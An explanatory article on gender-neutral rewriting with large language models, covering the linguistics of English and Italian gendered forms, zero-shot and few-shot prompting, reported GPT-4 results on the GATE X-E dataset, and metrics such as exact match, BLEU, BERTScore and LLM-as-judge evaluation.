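# Gender-neutral rewriting with large language models: zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and the reliability of the results

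## Gender-neutral rewriting and the ways to ask a model for it

Gender-neutral rewriting is rewording a text to remove unnecessary references to people's gender while keeping the rest of its meaning. In an English example from *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021), "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" becomes "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up." The rewrite removes only the information that the person is male. It does this by replacing gendered words, which are pronouns, nouns, titles or inflected forms that mark a person as male or female. In English, the usual replacement for a gendered pronoun is singular they, which means "they", "them" or "their" used for one person.

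Writers and institutions want such rewrites for their own documents. The European Parliament has guidelines for gender-neutral language, and Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) note in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* that institutions and universities endorse neutral wording. Sun and colleagues also had writing tools in mind, such as one that suggests neutral forms to someone drafting a job advertisement.

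The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean he, she or singular they, so a system translating it into English has to choose a pronoun, often without evidence, and tends to choose by stereotype. In *GATE X-E*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn such a translation into feminine, masculine and neutral versions, which a user could compare side by side. Researchers also rewrite text in bulk before training language models on it. In *GeNRe*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) built a French rewriter partly for this purpose, because a model can absorb and amplify the gender bias in its training text.

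### The case against masculine generics

Much of the motivation for gender-neutral rewriting comes from the worry that readers think of men when they see masculine generics, the masculine forms that writers use for mixed groups or for people of unknown gender. German "Politiker", for example, is grammatically masculine but is used for politicians of both sexes.

Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, tested this by repeating a 2001 experiment across twelve labs, with far more participants than the original 90. Participants took what looked like a survey about media and celebrities, which asked them to name three singers, three athletes, three politicians and three television hosts. The researchers varied only the form of the noun in the request. People who saw the masculine generic named an average of 2.47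 women out of twelve. The average rose to 3.6 with a word pair ("Politikerinnen und Politiker") and to 5.52 with a capital I inside the word ("PolitikerInnen"). The capital-I spelling differs from the feminine plural only in the capitalization of one letter, so some participants may have read it as a request for women.

Another group in the same experiment is more relevant to neutral rewriting. These participants saw a neutral request, which used neither a masculine nor a feminine form for the celebrities. Across six categories, they named only 1.19 times as many women as the masculine-generic group, and fewer than any group whose wording made women visible.

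The evidence on pronouns is weaker still. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* (Redl, Frank and colleagues, 2021) studied the Dutch word for "his" in sentences such as "Everyone was putting on his shoes". Eye-tracking showed a male bias only among male readers, and only where the context carried no gender stereotype. A second experiment, in which people judged the sentences, found no male bias. Accuracy is another reason to rewrite, whatever readers imagine. "He" is wrong for a woman or a non-binary person, and a writer who does not know someone's gender has no basis for choosing it.

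### English pronouns and verbs

Most of the work in English falls on a small set of pronouns.

| Role in the sentence | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | he | she | they |
| Object | him | her | them |
| Possessive determiner (before a noun) | his | her | their |
| Possessive pronoun (on its own) | his | hers | theirs |
| Reflexive | himself | herself | themselves or themself |

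Search-and-replace is not enough for gender-neutral rewriting because some gendered pronouns have more than one neutral counterpart. "Her" becomes "them" in "This pen belongs to her" but "their" in "This is her pen". The examples in *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) illustrate the same problem with "his", which becomes "their" in "It is his book" but "theirs" in "The book is his". Contractions can also be ambiguous, since "he's" becomes "they're" in "he's tired" but "they've" in "he's left". A rewriter therefore has to consider the word's grammatical role to choose the right replacement.

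*GATE X-E* includes the sentence "She gave her her umbrella", where the first "her" is an object pronoun and the second is a possessive. The gender-neutral version is "They gave them their umbrella". It is grammatical, but a reader can no longer tell whether one person or several handed over the umbrella. Sun and colleagues excluded sentences about more than one person from their test to avoid this kind of ambiguity.

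Verbs are the other difficulty, because "they" takes a plural verb even when it stands for one person. "He grows" becomes "they grow", and "she was" becomes "they were". Only verbs whose subject is the replaced pronoun change. In the fireman sentence, "is" stays because its subject is "dream". In "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark", both verbs have to change, although "dances" is far from the pronoun. Most past-tense verbs, such as "asked", need no change.

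Most gendered nouns can be replaced using a list of neutral equivalents, such as "firefighter" for "fireman" and "layperson" for "layman". A few have no neutral equivalent in common use. "Nibling" means a niece or nephew, but it is so rare that Rarrick and colleagues supplied no neutral version for sentences that would have needed it.

Even with these complications, making an English sentence gender-neutral changes few words. Sun and colleagues assembled 500 gendered sentences with neutral versions, and about one word in eight differed between the two.

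### Italian and other grammatical-gender languages

In grammatical-gender languages, such as Italian and French, nouns have a gender, and articles, adjectives and some verb forms agree with it. Piergentili and colleagues give the example "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati", in which every word except the auxiliary "sono" is masculine. The English equivalent, "All the senators have been informed", contains no gendered words.

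Their neutral version is "Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione", or "Every member of the Senate has received the information". "Membro" is a masculine noun, but it applies to a person of any gender. The switch from being informed to receiving information removes the participles that would have agreed with the senators. These changes leave very little of the original wording.

A speaker's own gender can show in the same way. In "Spero di essere stato chiaro su questo punto" ("I hope I have been clear on this point"), "stato" and "chiaro" mark the speaker as male. A professional's neutral version is "Spero di avere espresso con chiarezza questo punto" ("I hope I have expressed this point with clarity").

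Rewording on this scale can shift the meaning far more than changing "her" to "their" can. Piergentili and colleagues therefore include in their definition of the task that the rewrite should change the sentence only as much as neutrality requires.

### What a chat model does with a prompt

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. A chat model is a large language model trained further to follow instructions, and the prompt is the text that someone gives it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model produces an answer. The model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses the prompt and whatever it has written so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands, and converts the scores into probabilities. A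 procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

The probability of "them" after "This pen belongs to" depends on the whole context, including the original sentence, so nobody has to write a rule that separates the two uses of "her". The drawback is that the model also generates every word that should stay the same. Even copying "dream" from the prompt is a prediction, though usually a very safe one. A chat model can therefore drop a clause or swap an adjective, whereas a search-and-replace program changes only the words on its list.

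### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

The simplest request is a zero-shot prompt, an instruction with no worked examples. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) includes a nearly zero-shot prompt, written to produce neutral versions of gendered sentences for a dataset. Its instructions are to replace every pronoun, noun or name that refers to a male or female person, keep the meaning, and return only the rewritten sentence. They also cover stereotyped adjectives, with the change from "emotional woman" to "sentimental person" as a short illustration. "Emotional" does not mark anyone as female, so replacing it goes too far under the definition above, even though it follows the prompt.

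A few-shot prompt follows the instruction with a few example inputs and their correct rewrites. For English it might consist of the instruction "Rewrite each sentence so that it marks no one's gender, and change nothing else", and then these lines:

- This is her pen. → This is their pen.
- This pen belongs to her. → This pen belongs to them.
- The train left at noon. → The train left at noon.
- The book is his. →

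The model continues the text after the last arrow, and the examples make some continuations more probable than others. They show that the answer should be a sentence without commentary, that "her" has two replacements, and that a sentence with no gendered word should stay unchanged. An instruction could state all of this, but its author would have to think of each point beforehand.

The terms zero-shot and few-shot come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In the few-shot setting, Brown and colleagues typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the limited text it could process at once. A prompt with a single example is called one-shot. The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, do not change in any of these settings. The examples affect an answer only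 because they are part of the text from which the model predicts, so they have no effect on a later request that leaves them out. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. These results are little evidence of how much examples help a current model rewrite a sentence, because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and the task is different. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current Claude models, still recommends using examples that resemble the real inputs and vary enough to cover unusual cases. It adds that examples still work with models that reason before they answer. This is a developer's guidance, without published measurements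 for rewriting.

### Temperature and repeatability

The same prompt can produce different rewrites on different occasions, because the decoder may draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters. If *z* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, the probability of token *v* is

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

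where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, "their" with a score of 3 and "her" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unmodified, "their" has a probability of 88%. At 0.5 it rises to 98%, and at 2 it falls to 73%. At temperature 0 the decoder always takes the likeliest token.

A low temperature suits rewriting because most sentences have only a few acceptable answers, so variety is of little use. It doesn't help when a model scores "her" above the correct word, because at temperature 0 the model will make that mistake every time.

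Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs either. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large model whose weights anyone can download, and got 80 different completions. The completions differed because the way servers group requests into batches slightly alters the arithmetic. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 completions matched. Some newer models do not offer a temperature setting. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature a user sends, so researchers cannot repeat an older temperature 0 experiment on it.

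### Rules and fine-tuning

Prompting is the newest way to automate gender-neutral rewriting. A rule-based rewriter replaces gendered words using fixed rules and word lists, often with a parser that identifies each word's grammatical role. Fine-tuning trains a model further on pairs of gendered and neutral sentences and, unlike prompting, changes its weights. It usually takes thousands of pairs or more, while a few-shot prompt needs only a handful.

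## Deciding what to change and what to keep

Any method of gender-neutral rewriting requires first deciding which words count as gendered and which of those to keep. A prompt such as "Make this gender-neutral" specifies neither, so the model's output may be inconsistent from one sentence to the next.

### Pronouns, nouns and titles

The narrowest option is to change only pronouns. This works well when the nouns are already neutral, as when "The applicant must sign his form" becomes "The applicant must sign their form". It works badly with a gendered noun, because "The actress forgot her lines" becomes "The actress forgot their lines", which still marks the actress as female and suggests that the lines belonged to someone else.

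Changing nouns as well avoids this problem, but many neutral nouns cover more people than the nouns they replace. The University of Fribourg, in *Inclusive langage, 4 issues*, recommends "Professors and their partners were invited" over "Professors and their wives were invited". "Partners" includes husbands and people who are not married. The host probably meant to include them, but nobody can tell from the original sentence. The university also prefers "parents" to "mothers" in a sentence about who can use its childcare service. The same swap in a sentence about maternity leave could misstate the rules.

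### Gender that only the translation marks

Some gendered words carry information, while others are incidental. Rarrick and colleagues at Microsoft built the GATE X-E dataset around this distinction. They call a person an "arbitrarily gender-marked entity" if a pronoun or noun marks the person's gender in a translation but nothing marks it in the source sentence.

One example is the Turkish sentence "Kardeşine ziyarete gelip gelmeyeceğini sordu", translated into English as "He asked his sister if she would visit". "Kardeş" means a sibling of either sex, and nothing in the Turkish marks the gender of the person asking, so both people are arbitrarily gender-marked in the translation. Each can be female, male or neutral in English, which makes nine valid versions, including the translation above and "They asked their sibling if they would visit".

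If the Turkish sentence begins with "Kız kardeşine" instead, the sibling is a sister. The usual English translation is the same, but "sister" and "she" must stay. Only the gender of the person asking is unspecified, so there are three valid versions, and the neutral one is "They asked their sister if she would visit".

The English sentence alone does not show which of these neutral versions is correct. Someone editing an English document has no Turkish source to consult but faces a similar problem. The editor may know that the text is about a particular sister, but the model has no access to that fact unless the prompt or the surrounding text makes it clear.

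GATE X-E contains between 1,250 and 1,850 examples for each of four source languages that lack gendered personal pronouns: Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. The sentences come from sources such as film subtitles, TED talks and European Parliament debates, and annotators fluent in English and the source language wrote the feminine, masculine and neutral English versions. About 20–30% of the examples mention nobody whose gender is arbitrary, so the correct response is to leave them unchanged.

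Rarrick and colleagues divide the remaining sentences into two types. In pronoun-only sentences, only the English pronouns mark gender. The source languages have no gendered pronouns, so a rewriter can normally change every "he" and "she" without working out who each one refers to. Gendered-noun sentences contain words such as "sister" or "uncle", and a rewriter has to check each of these nouns against the source and then work out which pronouns refer to it. If the source of "His uncle talks to himself" specifies an uncle, the correct neutral version is "Their uncle talks to himself".

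### GPT-4 on pronouns and nouns

Rarrick and colleagues tested GPT-4 on both types of sentence. They used a step-by-step prompt that first had GPT-4 list the people in the English sentence with the gendered words that referred to them, find the matching words in the source, and check whether those words marked gender. GPT-4 then had to identify the people whose gender was arbitrary and write neutral, feminine and masculine versions that changed only the words for those people.

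The prompt also included three worked examples for each source language. In two of the Turkish examples, including "My mother ate her lunch alone", the right answer was "None", meaning the translation should stay as it was. The prompt also instructed GPT-4 not to assume that couples are heterosexual.

The researchers measured exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs identical to the human-written version. The table gives the results for neutral output, with ranges that cover originals referring to women, men, or one of each.

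| Source language | Pronoun-only sentences | Sentences with gendered nouns | Sentences that should not change | The same, if neutral pronouns are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 98–99% | 45–63% | 80% | 92% |
| Finnish | 97–98% | 53–57% | 88% | 95% |
| Hungarian | 97–99% | 56–76% | 84% | 95% |
| Persian | 96–98% | 54–58% | 53% | 91% |

GPT-4 is several generations behind current models, so these figures are more useful for identifying hard sentences than for predicting how a model would score today. Rarrick and colleagues also tested the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo, but just on pronoun-only sentences.

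Part of the gap between pronouns and nouns comes from the scoring. For "Mr. President", the reference had "Honored President". GPT-4 often wrote "Honorable President", "Chairperson" or "Honorable Speaker". At least some of these would satisfy most editors, but each counted as a failure. The effect was strongest in the Finnish data, which includes many parliamentary speeches.

Synonyms explain only part of the gap. For Turkish, one of the annotators classified the errors in every output that differed from the reference. The neutral versions of sentences with gendered nouns contained 381 errors. About 52% were nouns that GPT-4 should have changed but didn't, 39% were missed pronouns, and only 9% were changes that neutrality did not require. The neutral versions of pronoun-only sentences contained just eight errors, most of them missed pronouns.

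The pattern was reversed for Turkish sentences that should not have changed, where all 58 errors in the neutral versions were unneeded edits. About two-thirds affected pronouns and the rest nouns, as when GPT-4 turned "man" into "person" although the Turkish specified a man. In the other three languages, GPT-4 almost never handled such sentences correctly unless it answered "None". When it wrote alternatives, it nearly always changed something. A prompt should therefore give the model an explicit way to report that no change is needed.

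Many of the unneeded edits were like the change from "the man has something under his coat" to "the man has something under their coat". Counting these as correct, as in the last column of the table, raises the Persian score from 53% to 91%. Such edits are acceptable if the instructions are to neutralise every pronoun, but wrong if the instructions are to leave a known man's gender alone.

### Names and adjectives

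Many names suggest a person's gender but don't determine it. Rarrick and colleagues treat all names as unmarked for gender, and they explain in their prompt that a "Michael" could be a man or a woman. They apply the same rule to "Beyza wasn't able to finish her dinner". Beyza is usually a woman's name, but the Turkish sentence does not mark the person's gender, so the neutral version keeps the name and changes "her dinner" to "their dinner".

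The dataset prompt in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* takes the opposite approach. It changes "emotional woman" to "sentimental person" and includes an instruction to replace names such as "Mary" and "John" with neutral ones such as "Alex" and "Taylor". It also lists noun replacements, including "relative" for "uncle" or "aunt" and "betrothed" for "bride" or "groom".

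Following these instructions, a model could turn "John called his emotional aunt" into "Alex called their sentimental relative". The new sentence names the wrong caller. "Relative" could also mean a cousin or a grandparent, and "sentimental" suggests nostalgia, although the aunt may have been angry or upset. To make the caller's pronoun neutral, the model only needed to change "his" to "their". "Aunt" also marks gender, but English has no common neutral word with the same meaning.

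The prompt changes names because the researchers wanted neutral counterparts for synthetic sentences built around stereotyped adjectives, and the people in those sentences did not exist. The same prompt would be unsuitable for the minutes of a meeting, where changing a name would misreport who was there.

The researchers ran the prompt on Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. On 100 human-annotated sentences, the best version of the prompt was 96% accurate, and most of its errors were minor cases of neutralising too much. The researchers chose that version by its results on the same 100 sentences, so its accuracy on new ones may be somewhat lower. The score is also a poor measure of whether rewrites preserve meaning in the narrower sense, since a model that writes "sentimental person" has followed the prompt.

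### People whose gender is known or matters

A neutral pronoun can be wrong for a particular person. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 640 English texts that researchers at Apple use to test whether models add or change gender when they summarise or rewrite. It provides a useful starting policy, under which a model may follow the gender cues in the original, use neutral pronouns or use no pronouns. The model may not use a gendered pronoun that the original lacked or change a person's gender.

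This policy always permits changing "she" to "they", but Kotek and colleagues note that using a neutral pronoun for someone who has stated a preference for a gendered one may be misgendering, which means referring to a person in a way that does not match their gender. They describe misgendering as a known microaggression against transgender and non-binary people. If a transgender woman has asked her colleagues to call her "she", a program that changes every "she" to "they" overrides her request. *ProText* contains no such cases, and its creators suggest amending the policy for texts that do.

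The rule that names are unmarked needs the same exception. Rarrick and colleagues included a sentence about the Japanese film director Satoshi Kon in a few-shot prompt, with a correct rewrite that refers to "their 47th birthday". The example is fine as practice with pronouns, but Kon was publicly known as a man, and a biography would have no reason to hide it. The prompt should list the known people and their pronouns, because a model cannot work out a stated preference from a name.

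A second objection is that neutral wording can remove the point of a text. Renström (2025), in *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, urges caution because neutral wording may imply that gender makes no difference, when the experiences of women, men and transgender people differ greatly. A rewrite can also make a sentence false, as when "She was the first woman to lead the department" becomes "They were the first person to lead the department" although men had led it before.

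Gender-neutral rewriting should remove only unneeded references to gender. "Woman" is needed in the sentence about the department because the claim depends on it. This approach works only if the model can tell which references are needed, and examples can help it do so. *Acmite* (2026) includes a prompt for auditing a model's supposedly neutral responses, with five short demonstrations. In one, a female engineer stays female because the task specified her gender. In another, the response turned a neutral task about distress at work into a story about a woman who reports to a man, and the corrected version makes the participants gender-neutral.

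Some of the demonstrations don't suit an editor. In one, the original response emphasized a nurse's maternal warmth and reduced the nurse's clinical authority, and the correction describes a professional emergency response instead. This may be a good way to remove a stereotype, but it changes what the text says about the nurse.

### Singular they, paraphrases and new pronouns

Singular "they" is usually the smallest change that makes an English pronoun gender-neutral. Renström traces its use in place of "he" or "she" to the late 1300s, and reports that people accept it more readily for an unspecified person than for a particular one. In several studies, participants rated sentences using "they" for an unspecified person, such as any student, as more grammatical or less offensive. This matters when wording a job advertisement, but it doesn't justify withholding "they" from someone who uses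 it.

New pronouns such as "ze" are much less familiar than "they". In 2022, almost all the American participants in one study that Renström reviews knew that "they" could refer to a non-binary person, but only about a quarter knew "ze" as a non-binary pronoun. Other research found that some readers took "ze" for a misspelling of "he". Renström also cites evidence that people find "ze" more grammatical for a non-binary person than for people in general. A writer should therefore use "ze" for someone who has chosen it, but it is a poor default for an unknown applicant.

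"He or she" avoids the masculine generic but includes only two genders, so it does not meet the definition of neutral used here.

The main drawback of "they" is that it can sound plural, which can cause errors if a model later rewrites the text. When Kotek and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to make texts funnier, it sometimes turned one person into several. The roofer in "I called a roofer first. They came pretty quickly" became "These guys", and a neighbour called Mr. Jackson, whom the original also referred to as "they", became "the Jacksons".

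A paraphrase can avoid the singular pronoun. "Each student must bring his card" can become "Students must bring their cards" or "Each student must bring a card". The second version no longer requires the card to be the student's own, so it needs more care than changing the pronoun would. In English, paraphrasing is most useful where "they" could refer to two different people, but writers need it far more often in Italian.

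The instructions should specify even small choices of form. Rarrick and colleagues told GPT-4 to write "themselves" and never "themself". Either can be correct, but a document should use only one, and an exact-match test will count the other as an error.

### Whether neutral words still suggest men

Replacing a masculine word with a neutral one does not guarantee that readers will imagine women and men equally. In *Neutral is not fair enough*, Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023) tested this in French with nouns such as "élève" ("pupil"), which has the same form for a girl and a boy. The article "le" or "la" shortens to "l'" before a vowel, so "L'élève commençait à réviser" ("The pupil began to revise") does not mark gender.

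In the researchers' first experiment, 47 psychology students read sentences like this one, each followed by a second sentence that began with "il" ("he") or "elle" ("she"). They decided as quickly as possible whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation. The researchers had chosen 22 nouns that an earlier group rated as close to balanced between men and women. The students still took longer to accept continuations with "elle" (1,594 milliseconds on average, against 1,468 for "il") and were less accurate (84% correct, against 91%).

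A second experiment compared the neutral wording with "un·e élève", a contracted form that shows both the masculine and the feminine article. Continuations with "elle" were 181 milliseconds slower among students who read the neutral wording, but the difference was only 21 milliseconds among those who read the contracted form. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the two forms, possibly because it was high in both groups.

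Spinelli and colleagues offer two explanations. French speakers often use such nouns with masculine articles when they mean people in general, so the noun itself may have become associated with men. Alternatively, the bias may lie in how people interpret a neutral word. The researchers quote a French sentence in which "the entire village" leaves by canoe but the women and children stay behind.

An experiment in English that Renström describes supports the same conclusion. People read about a candidate for a job as an estate agent and then chose the candidate's photograph from a set. They chose men more often than chance would predict when the text used "the applicant" or singular "they". "He/she" and "ze" produced an even split between men and women, although around 60% of the participants did not know "ze" as a pronoun. Renström also cites research showing that people tend to imagine a man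 when they read the Finnish "hän" or the Turkish "o", even though neither language has a gendered pronoun to use instead. A rewriter cannot remove this kind of bias by removing gendered words when the text contains none.

Other studies have found little or no such bias. Spinelli and colleagues cite a French experiment in which people estimated the share of women in a group. The average estimate was between 49.1% and 50.0% for every gender-fair form, including the neutral one. Spinelli and colleagues suspect that tasks like this miss small differences, or that participants guess the purpose and adjust their answers. Their own study is also limited, because 108 of the 117 participants in its two experiments were women, and all 117 were psychology students at one university.

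More importantly, neither of their experiments included a masculine generic. They show that neutral nouns can leave some male bias, but not whether those nouns are an improvement on the masculine. *Beyond She and He*, a framework for studying gender-neutral pronouns, cites evidence that neutral forms and pair forms such as "he or she" both reduce the male bias that masculine forms cause. The German experiment by Brohmer and colleagues fits this view, since the neutral request led people to name more women than the masculine generic did, though 16% fewer than a word pair did.

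The effect may also depend on what researchers measure. Panzeri and Abbondanza (2025) showed people Italian job advertisements written in the masculine generic, with added feminine forms, or with the neutral ending "ə". The masculine generic did not make participants feel less motivated or included, and the two inclusive versions did not differ in their effects.

These studies suggest that neutral wording often reduces male bias compared with masculine generics, but may not remove it. Writers can use neutral wording if they only want to avoid stating an unknown gender, but if they want readers to think of women, they will probably do better to mention women.

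### A specification for a sample paragraph

Suppose a hospital wants a neutral version of this announcement:

> The new chairman will start on Monday, and he will choose his own deputy. Each nurse should give her timetable to Robin Hale before she goes on leave. On Friday, Dr Maria Ortiz will present her study of why women wait longer than men for pain relief. "A good doctor listens to his patients," she told the local newspaper.

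The hospital has not yet chosen the chairman, and Dr Ortiz has asked people to call her "she". A written specification could be as short as this:

- Change pronouns, nouns and titles that mark a person's gender, except where a rule below keeps them.
- Leave names as they are, and do not infer gender from them.
- Keep "she" and "her" for Dr Ortiz.
- Keep "women" and "men" in the description of the study.
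- Leave quotations exactly as they are.
- Use singular they, with "themselves" as the reflexive form. If "they" could refer to more than one person, reword the sentence instead.
- Change nothing else.

A rewrite that follows these rules would be:

> The new chair will start on Monday, and they will choose their own deputy. Each nurse should give their timetable to Robin Hale before going on leave. On Friday, Dr Maria Ortiz will present her study of why women wait longer than men for pain relief. "A good doctor listens to his patients," she told the local newspaper.

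"Before going on leave" replaces "before she goes on leave" because the "they" in "before they go on leave" could refer to the nurse or to Robin Hale. "His patients" is a masculine generic, but it stays because it quotes Dr Ortiz.

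## Measuring whether a rewrite is neutral and faithful

A rewrite of the hospital announcement could break the specification by leaving "chairman" in place, which is a missed change, or by turning "women wait longer than men" into "some patients wait longer than others", which is an unneeded edit. Evaluators therefore need two scores. Neutrality measures whether the rewrite changed every gendered word it should have, and faithfulness measures whether it left everything else intact.

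Neutrality and faithfulness scores are each easy to maximise alone. A program can get a perfect faithfulness score by returning the announcement unchanged, with its gendered words intact. It can get a perfect neutrality score by returning "The hospital has some news", which leaves out almost all of the announcement's content.

Averaging the scores hides this difference. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) describes a competition in gender-inclusive rewriting whose organisers averaged three percentages: removal of gender assumptions, neutrality of wording, and quality, which covered both fluency and meaning. A rewrite with 100% on the first two measures and 40% for quality gets 80%. One with 50% on the first two and 100% for quality gets only 67%, although many editors would prefer it because a leftover "he" is easier to spot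 than an altered fact.

Separate averages for neutrality and faithfulness don't show how many sentences are both neutral and faithful, which is mostly what an editor needs to know. If 90% of sentences are neutral and 90% are faithful, the share that are both could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

### Comparing a rewrite with a reference

The simplest measures compare the output with a reference rewrite, a correct neutral version written by a person. Exact-match accuracy is the share of outputs identical to their references. It tests neutrality and faithfulness together, because either a missed change or an unneeded edit prevents a match.

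Word error rate gives partial credit. It is the smallest number of word substitutions (*S*), deletions (*D*) and insertions (*I*) that would turn the output into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference (*N*):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

In an example from Rarrick and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to neutralise "She saw her play baseball". The reference rewrite is "They saw them play baseball", but the model wrote "They saw themselves play baseball". One word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. The original sentence, left unchanged, would have scored 40% because two of its words differ from the reference.

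A program that neutralises nothing has a much lower word error rate on longer sentences. About one word in eight changes in Sun and colleagues' sentence pairs, so copying every sentence unchanged would give a word error rate of only about 12%.

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts matching sequences of words. If *p*₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, and *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words, then

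$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where *B* is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference and equals 1 otherwise. People usually multiply the result by 100. In the baseball sentence, four of the five words match and two of the four pairs, but none of the longer sequences do, so BLEU is 0. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which prevents a single sentence from having such a drastic effect.

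None of these measures reflects how much an error matters. The table scores three of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs, ignoring punctuation.

| Output | Word in the reference | Exact match | Word error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They saw *themselves* play baseball. | them | No | 20% | 0 |
| They cannot be older than *me*. | I | No | 17% | 76 |
| In any case, I will tell them about the critical tone *their* House has adopted on this issue. | your | No | 6% | 84 |

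"Older than me" is ordinary English. In the last sentence, the model attributes the critical tone to a different parliament, yet this output has the best word error rate and BLEU of the three because only one word in a long sentence is wrong. BLEU also depends on where the mistake is, since one in the middle of a sentence breaks more word sequences than one at the end.

Rarrick and colleagues preferred exact match for their main results because BLEU and word error rate barely reflect whether a single wrong word is important. The choice of measure can change which system ranks first. On pronoun-only sentences translated from Turkish, GPT-3.5 Turbo with a zero-shot prompt did better than a rule-based rewriter on exact match but worse on BLEU and word error rate. The model got fewer sentences wrong but tended to change more words in those it did get wrong. BLEU also barely separated the systems,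 with every score in four source languages between 98.6 and 99.7.

Exact match works for English pronouns because there is usually one right answer. It is unreliable where neutral wording requires a paraphrase. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) had three professional translators per language neutralise the same 200 sentences. Their versions were identical in only 9.3% of cases in German, 11% in Spanish, 13.5% in Italian and 14.9% in Greek. An exact-match test with one translator's version as the reference would mark most of the other translators' work as wrong.

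### BERTScore and the human-level threshold

BERTScore can recognise a paraphrase. It uses BERT, a language model that represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. For each token in one text, BERTScore finds the token in the other text with the most similar vector, using the cosine of the angle between them. Averaging these similarities over the output's tokens gives a precision *P*, and averaging over the other text's tokens gives a recall *R*. The usual score combines them:

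$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Identical texts score 1, and a synonym earns most of the credit that the original word would have earned.

Piergentili and colleagues compared each Italian rewrite with its gendered input, so they did not need a reference. They used BERTScore rather than BLEU because BLEU would penalise the extensive rewording that Italian often needs. Earlier work had found BERTScore fairly insensitive to neutralisation, so they attributed low scores to other changes in meaning. For the same reason, BERTScore cannot measure neutrality, and an unchanged copy of the gendered input gets a perfect 1.

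A score such as 0.91 means little without a standard of comparison. Piergentili and colleagues obtained one by scoring neutral versions that professionals had written against the gendered originals. The mean was 0.9334 and the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual sentences varied, was 0.0546. They subtracted one from the other to get a threshold for human-level preservation of meaning:

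$$0.9334 - 0.0546 \approx 0.879$$

Subtracting a standard deviation is sensible for a single sentence, because good rewrites vary. But the researchers applied the threshold to each system's average over 750 sentences, and averages vary much less than individual sentences do. The standard error of the experts' mean is only 0.0546/√750, or about 0.002, so a system that averages 0.879 meets the threshold while scoring well below the experts. The threshold is easy to meet, and 41 of the 44 combinations of model and prompt in the study met it.

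A very high BERTScore can mean that the model changed too little. Qwen3 4B, a small model, averaged 0.970, compared with 0.933 for the professionals, because it left most sentences gendered. A score near the professionals' mean is therefore a better sign than a very high one, provided that neutrality is also high. BERTScore can also miss a small but serious error. Adding "not" to a long sentence reverses its meaning but barely lowers the score, because nearly every other token still has a close match. Fine-tuned models can also learn to exploit the measure.

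### A language model as judge of neutrality

The crudest way to measure neutrality is to count gendered words. For English, *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* counts the words in the output that appear on a list of gendered words and divides by the output's length. This method cannot distinguish a "he" that the rewrite missed from a "women" that a medical study needs to keep. It works even less well for Italian, because Italian also marks gender on adjectives and participles.

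Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, instead used language models to label text as gendered or neutral. They wrote four prompts, one for each combination of input and output. The input was either the text alone or the text with its English source, and the output was either a verdict alone or a list of labelled phrases followed by a verdict. Every prompt included the same eight worked examples.

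The instructions tell the model to consider social gender and ignore grammatical gender. Italian "la cittadinanza" ("the citizenry") is a feminine noun but counts as neutral, whereas "i cittadini" ("the citizens") counts as masculine. In one Spanish sentence, GPT-4o labelled "los ciudadanos" ("the citizens") and "se sientan estafados" ("feel swindled") as masculine and "víctimas sacrificadas" ("sacrificed victims") as neutral. A sentence counts as gendered if any phrase in it is gendered.

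Labelling the phrases first made the verdicts more accurate. On professional translations, half of them gendered and half neutral, GPT-4o's accuracy when given only the text rose from 75% to 84% in Italian, from 88% to 91% in German and from 79% to 89% in Spanish. The effect was much larger for a weaker judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. When it gave an immediate verdict on the Italian texts, it called almost everything gendered and recognised only 3% of the neutral ones. Labelling phrases first raised this to 60%.

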